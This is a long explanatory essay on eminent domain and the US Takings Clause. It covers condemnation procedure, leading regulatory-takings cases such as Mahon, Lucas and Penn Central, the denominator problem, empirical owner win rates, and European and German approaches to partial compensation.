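# Takings clauses and just compensation as a precedent for compensating people harmed by powerful actors

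## What does a state owe when it takes private property?

Eminent domain is a state's power to take private property without the owner's consent. Governments use it for roads, railways, schools and reservoirs, and most constitutions require them to pay for what they take. In the United States, the Takings Clause at the end of the Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The clause is a useful precedent for deciding what powerful actors owe the people they harm, because a government that pays under it has usually done nothing wrong.

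### A house condemned for a road

In 1963 a state and one of its counties condemned a home on 3.93 acres for a road. According to Chief Justice McDonald's opinion on appeal, a commission had awarded the owners $31,000, which was deposited with the court. A jury then valued the property at $40,000, so the trial court gave the owners judgment for the remaining $9,000. The case almost certainly arose in Texas, because McDonald also wrote the opinion when the State of Texas condemned 2.705 acres for a highway the next year, and Texas condemnation cases follow the same order of commission, deposit and jury.

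Texas governments follow much the same order today, but they must do more before they may sue. Once a city or highway department has chosen a route, state law requires it to make the owner a bona fide, or good-faith, offer. It must make an initial and a final offer in writing and share its appraisal with the initial one, according to the state transport department's copy of the *Landowner's Bill of Rights*, a notice that every affected owner must receive. The city of Rowlett, near Dallas, wants to demolish the Willis family's house to widen a two-lane road. The family turned down the city's final offer of $429,000, according to CBS News' *North Texas family fights to keep property's value amid city's plan*. They consider the offer well below the value of land under development a block away.

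When an owner refuses, the government files a condemnation suit, in which it must state the public use and confirm that it made the offer. The judge has 30 days to appoint three local landowners as special commissioners, according to the *Texas Landowner's Bill of Rights* published by CapMetro, Austin's transit agency. An older edition, the Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *Landowner's Bill of Rights*, describes the rest of the process. The commissioners hear evidence on the value of the land and on any loss in value to the part the owner keeps. They cannot decide whether the road is necessary or whether the use is public; an owner who disputes either point has to ask the court to dismiss the suit. The government may take possession as soon as it pays the award or deposits it with the court, even if one side appeals. The government pays the costs of the proceedings if the commissioners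 award more than it offered; otherwise the owner may have to pay them.

When a government takes part of a property, it and the owner often disagree about the loss to the remaining land. Court News Ohio's *Court Ends Dispute Over Payment for Roundabout Construction* describes a case in North Ridgeville, Ohio, where the city wanted part of a vacant corner lot for a roundabout. The city valued that part at $236,400 and the damage to the rest at nothing, and the owners refused.

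A trial can also go against the owner. Commissioners awarded Vernell and A. F. Ford of Texas $5,350 for about 13,500 square feet of land. The Fords appealed for more and withdrew the award, but the jury valued the land at $4,000. The trial court gave judgment for the State, according to Chief Justice Denton.

In most condemnations the only dispute is over the amount, and the government has the land while that is settled. Delaware's transportation department sued in July 2024 for former orchard land near Lewes and obtained possession the next month. Commissioners awarded the owner, Leslie Gay Knapp Marini, $4,238,400 in June 2026, according to CoastTV's *$4.2M awarded to Lewes landowner in DelDOT case*. She had already received $2,297,200 plus interest from the deposit after a judge released it in November 2025. Her lawyer argued in Delaware Public Media's *DelDOT loses $4 million eminent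 domain lawsuit* (2026) that she got what she was owed only because she could afford to litigate. He has an interest in that view, but the state's own expert had valued the land at barely half the final award.

### The words of the clause

The clause reads, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Lawyers find four elements in it, which the law professor William Baude and the lawyer Sarah Leitner explain in the Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause*.

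Property includes bank accounts, raisins and trade secrets as well as land. The Constitution does not define it, so courts look to state law, older principles of property law, historical practice and precedent to determine what the owner had.

Property is most clearly taken when the government condemns land and acquires the title. The state can also physically take property without acquiring title, by seizing or occupying it or authorising someone else to enter it, even if the occupied part is tiny or the entry is temporary. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps possession, but a rule restricts the property so severely that courts require payment. Regulatory takings are much harder to identify, and courts have separate tests for them.

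A state may take property only for *public use*, even if it pays compensation. Many nineteenth-century state courts asked whether the public could use the property, as with a railway or a mill serving the neighbourhood. The modern Supreme Court requires only a public purpose and mostly leaves legislatures to define it. It has accepted the clearance of blighted districts, the break-up of Hawaii's large estates and, in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the transfer of a private home to a private corporation for economic development. States can set stricter limits. The Office of the Attorney General of Texas tells owners that Texas law bars condemnation to raise tax revenue or foster economic development, and that they may have the right to buy the land back at the original price if the government makes no actual progress on the project within ten years.

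*Just compensation* should in principle leave the owner as well off financially as if the taking had never happened. But courts usually award fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, even when the owner's loss is greater.

### Where the rule came from

*The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes eminent domain as a traditional power of the state that predates the Constitution. Limits on this power are also older than the Constitution. Magna Carta (1215) forbade the king's constables and bailiffs to take anyone's corn or other goods without paying at once, unless the seller agreed to wait. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius named the power in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He described eminent domain (*dominium eminens*) as the state's superior right over its subjects' property, which it may use for the public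 advantage, and held that the state must then make good the loss, from public funds if possible. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen (1789) allowed the state to take property only for a legally established public necessity, and only after paying a just indemnity.

America's own precedents include the colonial charters of Massachusetts and the Carolinas and the constitutions of Vermont (1777) and Massachusetts (1780), which all provided for some compensation. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which governed the territories north-west of the Ohio River, required full compensation when the public needed a person's property or services. Yet no state asked for a takings clause when it ratified the Constitution. James Madison put one into his draft amendments without explaining why, Congress barely discussed it, and it became law with the rest of the Bill of Rights in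 1791. The framers therefore left little explanation of why the state should pay, so the case for compensation has to be argued on its merits.

The clause had little effect for about a century. In *Barron v. City of Baltimore* (1833), Chief Justice John Marshall held that it bound only the federal government, which at the time generally relied on the states to condemn the land it needed within their borders. The Supreme Court then recognised a general federal power of eminent domain within the states in 1875, and in 1897 it held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires the states to pay compensation as well. According to the Heritage Foundation essay, this was the first right in the Bill of Rights that the Court extended to the states in that way.

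### When the owner has to sue

In the cases so far, the government sues, admitting that it is taking property and asking a court to set the price. In inverse condemnation, the owner sues, claiming that the state has taken property without admitting it or paying. In an early example from 1871, the Supreme Court held that flooding authorised by the government was a taking under Wisconsin's constitution, even though nobody had condemned the land. The law professor Dave Owen examined federal claims of this kind filed between 2000 and 2014 and found that most came from military flights, flooding and the conversion of railway lines into trails.

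If the owner wins, just compensation is measured the same way. But it is harder to get, because the owner has to start the case, pay for it at first, and prove that a taking happened before anyone discusses the amount. Disputes over regulation normally reach the courts this way, since a legislature that passes a land-use rule rarely considers it a taking.

### Payment for a lawful act

Just compensation is what a state owes for taking property it was entitled to take, while damages are what a wrongdoer owes for breaching a duty. The amounts can be identical: a driver who carelessly wrecks a $40,000 house and a state that condemns one may both pay $40,000. But a court would not let the driver wreck houses in exchange for their market value, and would forbid it if an owner learned of the plan in time to ask. The state keeps the land, and it may condemn the house next door the following week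 on the same terms.

A federal judge voided a seizure in Johnston, Rhode Island, even though the town had deposited money to pay the owners. The Santoro family planned to build 254 homes on a 31-acre site there, and the mayor promised to use every power he had to stop them. The town then passed a resolution creating its own condemnation procedure, and the owners sued in federal court the next day. A day after that, without telling the owners, the town transferred the title to itself and asked a state court to accept $775,000 as payment, according to Reason's *Federal Court Slaps Down Rhode Island Town's Surprise Seizure of Family's Land* (2026). The federal judge, Melissa DuBose, ordered the town to give the title back. Her reasons included the town's failure to provide either a pledge of public credit or a clear procedure for owners to enforce their right to compensation, according to Providence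 Business News' *Federal judge voids Johnston eminent domain seizure*. A secure right to payment is thus one of the conditions for a lawful taking. Johnston can still condemn the site again if it follows the rules.

Damages can compensate owners for harm that an unlawful taking causes before they get their title back. *Ohio Court Rules Victims of Eminent Domain Abuse Must Be Made Whole* (2007), a press release from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such takings, reports that an Ohio judge held that a couple could recover compensation from both the city of Norwood and a private developer for the illegal use of eminent domain against their small business.

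As a precedent, the Takings Clause is distinctive because it requires compensation from an actor that broke no rule and may well have made the public better off. Victims of wrongdoing don't need the clause, because tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already makes private parties pay for harm they do wrongfully. In a few areas, such as blasting, tort law also makes them pay for harm they cause without fault.

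### Consent, price and who ends up better off

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gives the standard description of this arrangement. Under a property rule, someone who wants an entitlement must get the holder's consent, at whatever price the holder names. Under a liability rule, anyone who pays a price set by a court may take the entitlement. A homeowner is protected by a property rule against a neighbour who wants her house, but only by a liability rule against the state.

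Calabresi and Melamed accept the weaker protection mainly because owners can hold out. Suppose a road has to cross fifty parcels and is worthless with a gap in it. Each owner knows that the other forty-nine purchases are wasted without hers, so each can demand most of what the road is worth. The negotiations may fail even though every owner would have sold at a price the public could afford. Letting a court set the price stops owners from blocking the road to get more money, but it also stops them from refusing for honest reasons.

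Economists have two tests for whether such a forced sale is an improvement. A Pareto improvement, named after Vilfredo Pareto, makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed the idea in 1939, requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose a state takes a house worth $40,000 to its owner to build a road worth $100,000 to taxpayers after construction costs. This is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement even if the owner gets nothing, but it is a Pareto improvement only if the state pays the owner at least $40,000.

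| | Taxpayers | Owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road built, owner unpaid | +$100,000 | −$40,000 | +$60,000 |
| Road built, owner paid $40,000 | +$60,000 | $0 | +$60,000 |
| Same payment, but the house was worth $55,000 to its owner | +$60,000 | −$15,000 | +$45,000 |

Without payment, the road is only a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, since the taxpayers could cover the owner's loss but do not. Payment leaves the total unchanged and makes the project a Pareto improvement. The exception is in the bottom row, where an owner who values her home above its market price, as many people who have not put theirs up for sale presumably do, is worse off even after being paid. The example also omits the cost of valuing the house and disputing the figure, which took almost two years in Marini's case.

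### The strip and the rule

Compensation does not follow the size of the owner's loss, which suggests that it does not exist simply to make losers whole. A government that takes a forty-foot strip of someone's garden has to pay for the strip. A zoning law that forbids most building on the entire plot may cost the same owner many times as much, but the government usually owes her nothing because it is using its police power, the general power to regulate for health, safety and welfare. Baude and Leitner observe in the Heritage Foundation essay that courts rarely find a regulation to be a taking under the usual test. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), excerpted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes warned that people would stretch the police power further and further until private property disappeared. He wrote that a regulation that "goes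 too far" is a taking, a limit that settles few cases by itself.

Harm from the same highway can be compensable for one household but not for another. The Arizona Supreme Court allowed homeowners to recover the value their houses lost because they were close to a new road, which tripled their award from $6 million to $18 million (Rogers, Schulman and colleagues, 2025, *Arizona Supreme Court Expands Just Compensation Rights in Eminent Domain Case*). The state had condemned only easements, which are rights over land that someone else owns. A household that hears the same traffic but lost no easement would ordinarily have no such claim.

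The town of Johnston put the price of seizing the Santoro family's site at $775,000. It turned to seizure after a state housing law limited its power to use zoning to block a 254-home project there. If the town had been free to reject the project under its own zoning code, the family could have lost much of what the site was worth to them, and the town would most likely have owed them nothing.

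## When does a regulation that lowers value count as a taking?

When an owner brings an inverse condemnation suit over a rule, an American court applies up to three tests. It first asks whether the rule lets the government or anyone else occupy or enter the property. If not, it asks whether the rule leaves the land without any economic use. If the rule does either, it is a per se taking, and the government must pay however good its reasons were. All other rules go to the Penn Central balancing test, named after a case about New York's Grand Central Terminal, and owners rarely win under it. The size of the loss matters less than one might expect. Courts found a taking when a law let a cable company run a thin wire across a landlord's roof, but not when a law cost the terminal's owner millions of dollars a year in rent.

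### The coal under the Mahons' house

Before 1922 the Supreme Court generally treated regulation as an exercise of the police power that required no payment. That changed when the U.S. Supreme Court (1922) rejected a Pennsylvania law against mining that made houses sink, in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*. In an 1878 deed, a coal company had sold the surface of a plot but kept the right to remove all the coal underneath, and the buyer had accepted the risk and waived any claim for damage. In 1921 the state passed the Kohler Act, which prohibited mining anthracite, or hard coal, in a way that caused homes, public buildings or streets to subside. When the company gave notice that it would mine under the Mahons' house, they sued under the Act to stop it.

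Holmes wrote for the whole Court except Justice Louis Brandeis. He conceded that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every change in the law that lowered the value of someone's property. But a loss could become so large that the state had to use eminent domain and pay. The company's loss was that large, because coal that nobody can mine at a profit is worth about as little to its owner as coal that the state has seized. Holmes also thought that the public had only a small interest in one private house. The company's notice gave the family time to get out of danger, and the Act mostly did not apply where one person owned both the surface and the coal. A city that had paid for only the surface of its streets would have to buy the support as well.

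Brandeis thought there was no taking, because the state had not acquired or used the coal. It had only stopped a dangerous use of land, as it could stop a mine from releasing poisonous gas, and the company could resume mining if the danger passed. He also objected to how Holmes measured the loss. Holmes considered only the coal that had to stay in the ground, but Brandeis wanted to compare its value with that of the whole property, of which it might be a negligible part. He pointed out that a landowner could not defeat a limit on building heights by selling the space more than a hundred feet above the ground.

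The two justices also disagreed about what owners get in return for a restriction. Holmes had to distinguish an earlier law that the Court had upheld, which required neighbouring mines to each leave a pillar of coal along their boundary. The pillars would protect miners if the mine next door was abandoned and filled with water, so each company gained a barrier in return for the coal it lost. Holmes called this an *average reciprocity of advantage*, and lawyers still use the phrase for the idea that owners who bear the burden of a general rule also benefit from it.

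Suppose a town limits the height of all twenty houses in a street. The limit costs each owner $10,000, because she can no longer add a floor, but it gives her light and views worth $12,000, because her neighbours can't add one either. Every owner is $2,000 better off, and a compensation scheme would only tax the owners to pay the same owners. If the town restricts just one house, its owner loses $10,000 and gains nothing, while her neighbours get the benefit.

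Brandeis thought that reciprocity mattered when a law aimed to benefit property owners, as a drainage scheme does, but not when it protected the public from danger. The Court had let cities close a brickyard and a livery stable without asking what their owners got in return, which may have been only the advantage of living in a civilised community. Reciprocity would justify any law if that advantage counted as a return, but many ordinary safety rules would fail the test if only a direct benefit to the restricted land counted. The Court has never settled how much an owner must get back, and it now deals with dangerous uses mainly through a separate exception.

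The danger in Pennsylvania may have been smaller than Brandeis believed. The economist William Fischel found in *Regulatory Takings* (1995) that subsidence around Scranton was limited and episodic, and that the coal companies generally paid for the damage.

### Occupation and forced entry

Courts today first look for a physical invasion, because the rule against it is so strict. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a New York law prevented landlords from refusing cable television equipment. Jean Loretto's apartment building had a cable less than half an inch thick and two metal boxes on its roof. A state commission had set the usual payment to landlords at one dollar. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however small the space and however useful the purpose. An owner in Loretto's position can no longer use the space or keep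 the occupier out. An occupation is also easy to prove, whereas experts can disagree about how much value a property has lost. The ruling entitled landlords to payment, though not necessarily to more than one dollar.

The same rule covers personal property. A federal program to stabilize raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that this was a taking. It accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much without being a physical taking.

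In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms to recruit workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The organisers did not occupy the farms permanently, but the Court held by six votes to three that the regulation was a per se taking, according to Jensen in *U.S. Supreme Court Says Regulation Granting Unions Access to Private Farms*. The majority reasoned that California had taken a right to enter the land and given it to the unions. The length of the entry now affects only how much the government owes, as Runkel explains in *SCOTUS*.

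Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that California had merely regulated the growers' right to keep people out, so the Court should have applied the balancing test. The majority tried to limit its rule by excluding isolated trespasses, most health and safety inspections, and businesses already open to the public.

### A beach lot without a house

Even if nobody has invaded the property, an owner can win automatically by showing that the rule left her land with no economic use. David Lucas, a developer, bought two lots on the Isle of Palms in South Carolina in 1986, planning to build houses. Two years later, the state's Beachfront Management Act barred any permanent habitable structure on the lots (Brown and Merriam 2017, *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas*). A trial court found that the lots were now worthless and that the state had taken them. South Carolina's supreme court ruled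 that this was not a taking, because the Act prevented serious harm to the public.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lucas by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a regulation that denies all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's existing law of property or nuisance already prohibited the use. The majority accepted the trial court's finding that Lucas's lots were worthless, which Justice Harry Blackmun doubted. He argued that Lucas could still sell them to neighbours or to people who would enjoy being near the ocean without a house.

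The word "all" makes the test very narrow, though courts do not apply it quite literally. Brown and Merriam cite a federal appeals decision that found a total taking after a 99.4% loss. Scalia admitted in a footnote that an owner who loses 95% of the value may get nothing, while an owner who loses everything recovers in full. If the lot was worth $1 million, the owner who loses everything is paid $1 million, while the one who loses 95% may be left with only $50,000 worth of land. Governments can exploit this gap by stopping just short of 100%, as a Harvard Law Review comment quoted by Sterk (2004) observed.

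### Grand Central's missing tower

Most claims involve neither an invasion nor a total loss, and courts judge these claims by the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York created its Landmarks Preservation Commission in 1965, after the demolition of the original Penn Station (Winesett, *A Taking by Another Name*). The city designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark in 1967. The next year its owner, the Penn Central company, signed a contract with a developer to put an office tower on top, and the commission refused permission (Thrasher 2025, *Daunting Odds*). The developer had promised Penn Central $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterwards.

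Justice William Brennan, writing for a majority of six, considered the economic impact of the law, how far it interfered with investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

Courts usually measure economic impact by comparing the property's value with and without the rule. The Supreme Court has never said how large the loss must be. One federal appeals court held that a 92.5% loss was not enough, while a court that hears claims against the federal government found a taking after a loss of about 87%.

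Investment-backed expectations are what an owner could reasonably count on when buying or building. Penn Central had run the terminal as a railway station with shops and offices for 65 years. The law let the company continue that use and earn a reasonable return, so in the Court's view it had lost only an opportunity to earn more.

The character of the action depends partly on how closely the rule resembles a seizure and partly on how it spreads its burdens. The city had not physically invaded the terminal, and it had designated hundreds of other landmarks under the same law. It also allowed Penn Central to transfer its unused building rights to nearby plots, which reduced the loss even if the rights were worth less there.

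Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that the law lacked the reciprocity that justifies ordinary zoning. When a city limits every building in a district, each owner gains from the limits on her neighbours. New York had chosen about 400 buildings from more than a million, and their owners bore a cost to benefit everybody else. Brennan replied that the law was part of a comprehensive plan, and that Penn Central also benefited from the preservation of the city's landmarks.

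Smaller owners can face the same problem. Winesett describes Tom Messina, who ran a diner in Denver for twenty years and planned to retire on the money from its sale. In 2019 a developer who wanted to build apartments offered him $4.8 million for the site, but a local group petitioned the city to make the diner a landmark. If the city had agreed, the price would have fallen sharply and Messina would probably have received no compensation.

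### What *Lingle* removed

In 1980 the Supreme Court wrote that a regulation is a taking if it does not substantially advance a legitimate state interest, so for the next 25 years owners could also demand payment on the ground that a law was useless. The oil company Chevron made this argument against Hawaii, which had capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their petrol stations. The cap was 15% of a dealer's gross profits on petrol plus 15% of gross sales of other products (Wolf 2026, *Cornerstones and Keystones*). Chevron's expert testified that the cap would not lower petrol prices, and the lower courts ruled for the company.

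In *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A. Inc.* (2005), a unanimous Supreme Court abandoned that test. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that a law's effectiveness has nothing to do with how heavily it burdens an owner or who else shares the burden. An owner may lose almost nothing to a pointless law and be ruined by a very effective one. Someone who thinks a law is irrational can challenge it under the Due Process Clause, and if she wins, the court will strike it down even if the state offers to pay.

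O'Connor found that the remaining tests were all meant to identify rules that amount in practice to the government seizing property or ousting its owner. An owner does not need to show that the regulation was foolish, and showing this would not help her much.

### Conditions on a permit

Separate rules apply when a government grants a building permit on condition that the owner gives something up. The Court held in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) that the condition must relate to the harm that the building would cause, and in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) that it must be roughly proportionate to that harm. A city may require a shop that brings more traffic to contribute to the road outside, but not to donate an unrelated park. The Court extended these limits to demands for money in 2013. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) involved a man who had paid a traffic fee of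 more than $23,000 to put up a manufactured home. The Court held that the limits also apply to standard charges set by legislatures.

### Ten acres, nine of them worthless

Both *Lucas* and the economic-impact factor depend on what fraction of the property's value the rule destroys. The denominator is the property's value before the rule, so a court has to decide what counts as "the property." Lawyers call this the denominator problem.

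Suppose a woman owns ten acres worth $100,000 each, and a wetlands rule makes nine of them worthless. She has lost $900,000, but the percentage of value she has lost depends on which acres are counted, as the table shows.

| Property that the court considers | Value before | Value after | Loss | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine restricted acres | $900,000 | $0 | 100% | Per se taking; the government owes $900,000 |
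| All ten acres | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 90% | Balancing test; probably no payment |
| The ten acres and forty more that she owns next door | $5,000,000 | $4,100,000 | 18% | Balancing test; almost certainly no payment |

Holmes and Brandeis had disagreed about this in *Mahon*, and Brandeis's approach has mostly prevailed. *Penn Central* required courts to look at the parcel as a whole, so the air above the terminal did not count as separate property. In 1987 the Court upheld another Pennsylvania law against subsidence, which made companies leave half the coal under certain buildings in place. This came to 27 million tons, less than 2% of the coal in the companies' mines, and the Court refused to treat it as separate property.

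Owners therefore have a reason to divide their land. If the woman in the example had sold the dry acre to her brother before the rule took effect, she would own nine acres and could claim a total loss. Justice John Paul Stevens predicted in his *Lucas* dissent that developers would start to market specialised interests in land for this purpose. Brown and Merriam likewise conclude that *Lucas* gives owners an incentive to make private agreements that shrink the denominator, and that doing so remains the key to winning such a claim.

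The Court tried to settle the matter in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). The Murr siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River and wanted to sell one to pay for work on a cabin on the other. Local rules treated small adjoining lots with the same owner as one lot, so the siblings could not sell or build on them separately. According to the Federalist Society's *Finding the Denominator in Regulatory Takings Cases*, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals relied on what it considered a well-established rule that adjoining land under common ownership counts as a whole.

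The U.S. Supreme Court chose a more flexible test, based on whether an owner would reasonably expect the law to treat her land as one parcel. Judges must consider how state and local law divides the land, its physical characteristics, and how the restricted part affects the value of the rest. JD Supra's *Redefining the Denominator* explains that all three factors favored treating the Murrs' lots as one parcel, because Wisconsin law had merged them, they lay side by side on a river where an owner should expect regulation, and they were worth more together. Appraisers valued the combined property at $698,300, about 9% less than the $771,000 it would have been worth if the family could have built on each lot separately. The second lot alone, with no right to build, was worth only $40,000.

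Chief Justice John Roberts dissented with two colleagues. In all but exceptional cases, he would have used state-law boundaries to define the parcel, and considered fairness only afterwards. He worried that the majority counted the government's interest in regulating twice, first when choosing the parcel and again when deciding whether the regulation went too far.

Under *Murr*, a court would almost certainly treat the ten acres owned by the woman with the wetland as one parcel, if she bought them under one deed and the county taxes them as one plot. Her loss could also be smaller than 90%. If buyers would pay $250,000 for the dry acre because nobody can ever build on the marsh beside it, the ten acres have fallen in value from $1 million to $250,000, a loss of 75%. An owner with a loss of that size has little chance of winning under the balancing test.

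### How often owners win

*An empirical study of implicit takings* (Krier and Sterk, 2016) is the largest count of takings decisions, covering more than 2,000 reported cases in state and lower federal courts between 1979 and 2012. Owners almost always lost when they challenged regulations. But they won 30.3% to 33.3% of cases in which the government had flooded their land or damaged it by running roads, sewers or other services. That is more than three times their success rate against regulation, which was therefore about 10% at most.

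Krier and Sterk found that a fall in value was virtually never enough by itself to make a regulation a taking. Owners who won had usually shown that the regulation interfered with an existing use of the land or forced them to spend money to continue that use. Higher courts also overturned some of these wins, including 9 of the 20 decisions that found a taking in disputes over tenant-protection laws.

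Federal appeals show much the same pattern. Thrasher, then a law student, searched Westlaw for "regulatory takings" and kept the appeals decisions that directly addressed such a claim. Owners won 24 of 366 cases (6.6%) from the mid-1970s to 2023. They won 6 of 28 in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and none of 18 in the Third. The count leaves out the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most takings suits against the federal government.

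Blevins (2025), in *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings*, reports that owners won 28 of 235 *Penn Central* cases in state courts, or 11.9%. He works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that represents owners against governments, so his complaints about the courts should be read with some caution, though his figure makes owners' prospects look somewhat better than Thrasher's does. In more than half of the appellate decisions he read, the court did not consider all three factors. No owner won when the court relied on economic impact alone, while several winners had persuaded the judges that the rule burdened them more than other owners.

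Brown and Merriam found only 28 successful total-loss claims under *Lucas* in 25 years, or 1.6% of more than 1,700 cases. However, they counted every case in two legal databases that cited *Lucas*, and courts also cite it for other reasons. Many of the owners in these cases presumably never claimed a total loss, so the success rate among those who did must be higher.

These percentages are not the chance that a particular owner would win. Governments may settle the strongest claims or grant an exception before trial, which leaves judges with weaker ones. But settlements probably don't explain all of the gap between regulation and flooding claims, since governments can settle flooding claims too.

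### Should governments pay more often?

The law professor Richard Epstein argues in *Takings* (1985) that governments should compensate owners far more often. He treats ownership as a bundle of rights to possess, use and dispose of a thing, so a government that removes any of these rights has taken part of the property. It doesn't matter how much the owner has left, just as a thief who steals one of your two cars isn't excused because you still have the other. He therefore counts zoning, rent control and even many taxes as takings in principle. He would not require payment when the government stops an owner from wronging others, for example by polluting their land, or when the rule itself gives the owner benefits worth as much as she loses.

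Epstein's approach would remove the denominator problem. The wetland owner would receive $900,000 whether the court considered nine acres or ten, provided that filling the marsh would not have wronged her neighbours. The twenty owners under the common height limit would get no money, since each has already gained more than she lost, but the single restricted owner would get $10,000. These results match many people's sense of fairness better than a rule that pays for a cable and not for a tower.

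The difficulty with Epstein's definition of a taking is that it would cover so many laws. Officials would have to estimate every owner's gains and losses each time a town changed its zoning plan, and many useful rules would cost more to administer than they were worth. Holmes made his concession in *Mahon* for this reason. Epstein accepts much of the consequence and would hold large parts of modern regulation and redistribution unconstitutional. Someone who thinks a legislature may redistribute wealth will see this as a reason to reject his definition.

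Thrasher reports that supporters of *Penn Central* praise its flexibility, which lets judges weigh the facts of each case and reach a fair accommodation between owners and the government. Bright-line rules create their own injustices, such as paying nothing for a 95% loss in value and full compensation for a 100% loss. Critics answer that nobody can tell what the test requires, and Justice Clarence Thomas has called it a "standardless standard", as Blevins notes. The complaint is partly right, since lawyers cannot predict which owners will win, but owners lose about nine times in ten, which makes the test fairly predictable overall.

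Krier and Sterk suggest that judges leave regulation to the political process rather than try to measure fairness to each owner. On this view, judges step in more readily when the people who caused the harm do not answer to voters. Voters can remove a village board that passes an unpopular zoning rule, but not an engineer who floods a farm. This explanation fits the figures well, but elections offer little protection to an owner like Messina, whose neighbours can all vote and may all want his diner preserved.

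The Supreme Court has been moving towards firmer rules that favour owners. *Per Se Non-Takings* points out that judges also use firm rules against owners, rejecting a surprisingly wide range of claims without balancing. Wolf accuses the Roberts Court of overruling parts of six takings precedents without admitting it, by ignoring or neutralising their essential language. For example, *Loretto* applied its strict rule to permanent occupations, but *Cedar Point* extended it to visits of three hours. In *Lucas*, the Court suggested that owners of personal property should expect regulation to make it worthless occasionally, but in *Horne* it gave raisins the same protection as land against physical seizure.

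Wolf wants the Court to justify such changes openly, using the factors it applied in *Dobbs* (2022) when it overturned the constitutional right to abortion. These include the quality of the earlier reasoning and how much people have relied on it. He would require this even where the discarded language was not strictly part of the earlier ruling, if later courts had built on that language or the original majority had depended on it.

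Wolf's case is strongest on *Cedar Point*, because the Court had expressly said in *Loretto* that temporary invasions call for a more complex balancing. His case is weaker on *Sheetz*, which all nine justices joined. The earlier cases had involved individual permits, so the Court could extend them to standard charges without contradicting what it had decided. Wolf acknowledges that lawyers find it hard to separate a ruling from the remarks around it. The changes he describes have mostly expanded the law on physical takings and permit conditions, and courts still apply the *Penn Central* test when an owner's land merely falls in value.

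### Paying part of the loss

European courts can require payment for a regulation without calling it a taking of the whole property. The property article of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, and also covers outright deprivation and controls on use. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights considered two properties in central Stockholm that the city had permission to expropriate but never took. The permission lasted 23 years for the Sporrong estate and 8 for Mrs Lönnroth's property, and the owners were barred from building for even longer. They could still use their buildings and, in theory, sell them.

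The Court held by ten votes to nine that Sweden had violated the owners' rights. It found no deprivation, since they had kept their property, but it asked whether the state had struck a *fair balance* between the public interest and the individual. It found that the owners had borne an individual and excessive burden. Sweden could have made this burden acceptable by letting them seek a shorter time limit or claim compensation, but its law allowed neither. In 1984 the Court awarded the Sporrong estate 800,000 Swedish kronor and Mrs Lönnroth 200,000.

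An American court would probably have applied the *Penn Central* balancing test to the same facts. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and left such delays to that test. An owner who wins under it normally receives the full market value of what the government took, for as long as it took it, and an owner who loses receives nothing. A judge who thinks the owner of the wetland deserves $300,000 of her $900,000 cannot award her that amount. European judges can award a partial amount, but they give up some certainty, because the fair balance test has no more precise a threshold than *Penn Central*.

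German constitutional law also allows partial payment, but for different reasons. It reserves the word expropriation for cases in which the state acquires property, and treats other restrictions as laws that define the content and limits of ownership. Such a law must be proportionate, and a legislature can sometimes make a disproportionate law valid by easing the burden on owners. The Federal Constitutional Court applied this to historic buildings in 1999. It held that an owner must accept that she cannot put a protected building to its most profitable use, but that the state cannot simply forbid demolition when no reasonable use remains. To ease the burden, the legislature must try exemptions and transitional rules before it turns to payment.

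Germany's nuclear phase-out tested the same principle on a much larger scale. A 2002 law allotted each nuclear power station a fixed amount of electricity that it could still generate. In 2010 parliament increased these amounts, extending the stations' lives by about twelve years on average. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, it withdrew the extension and set fixed closing dates. Three power companies claimed that Germany had expropriated them.

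In December 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected that claim because the state had not acquired anything, and it upheld the phase-out. It also refused compensation for the loss of the extra quantities of electricity granted in 2010, which the companies had not earned by their own effort. But two of the companies could no longer use all of the quantities promised in 2002, and some had invested in their plants during the few months when the extension was in force. Parliament had to provide a reasonable settlement for these losses, which could be longer running times, a right to sell unused quantities, or money. If it chose money, it did not necessarily have to pay full value. The government and four operators agreed in 2021 on payments of about €2.4 billion.

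## Which losses does the state impose without paying?

Courts reject some claims without applying the *Penn Central* balancing test, because a fixed rule bars payment for that kind of loss. *Per Se Non-Takings* sorts these rules into two groups. Under some, the owner never had the right she claims to have lost, such as a right to flood her neighbours. Under others, she had the right, but courts think the government's reason for destroying it, such as a fire or a war, excuses the government from paying. Taxes are also exempt. A judge must still decide whether the facts fit one of these rules, and some of the balancing happens at that point.

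### Harmful uses

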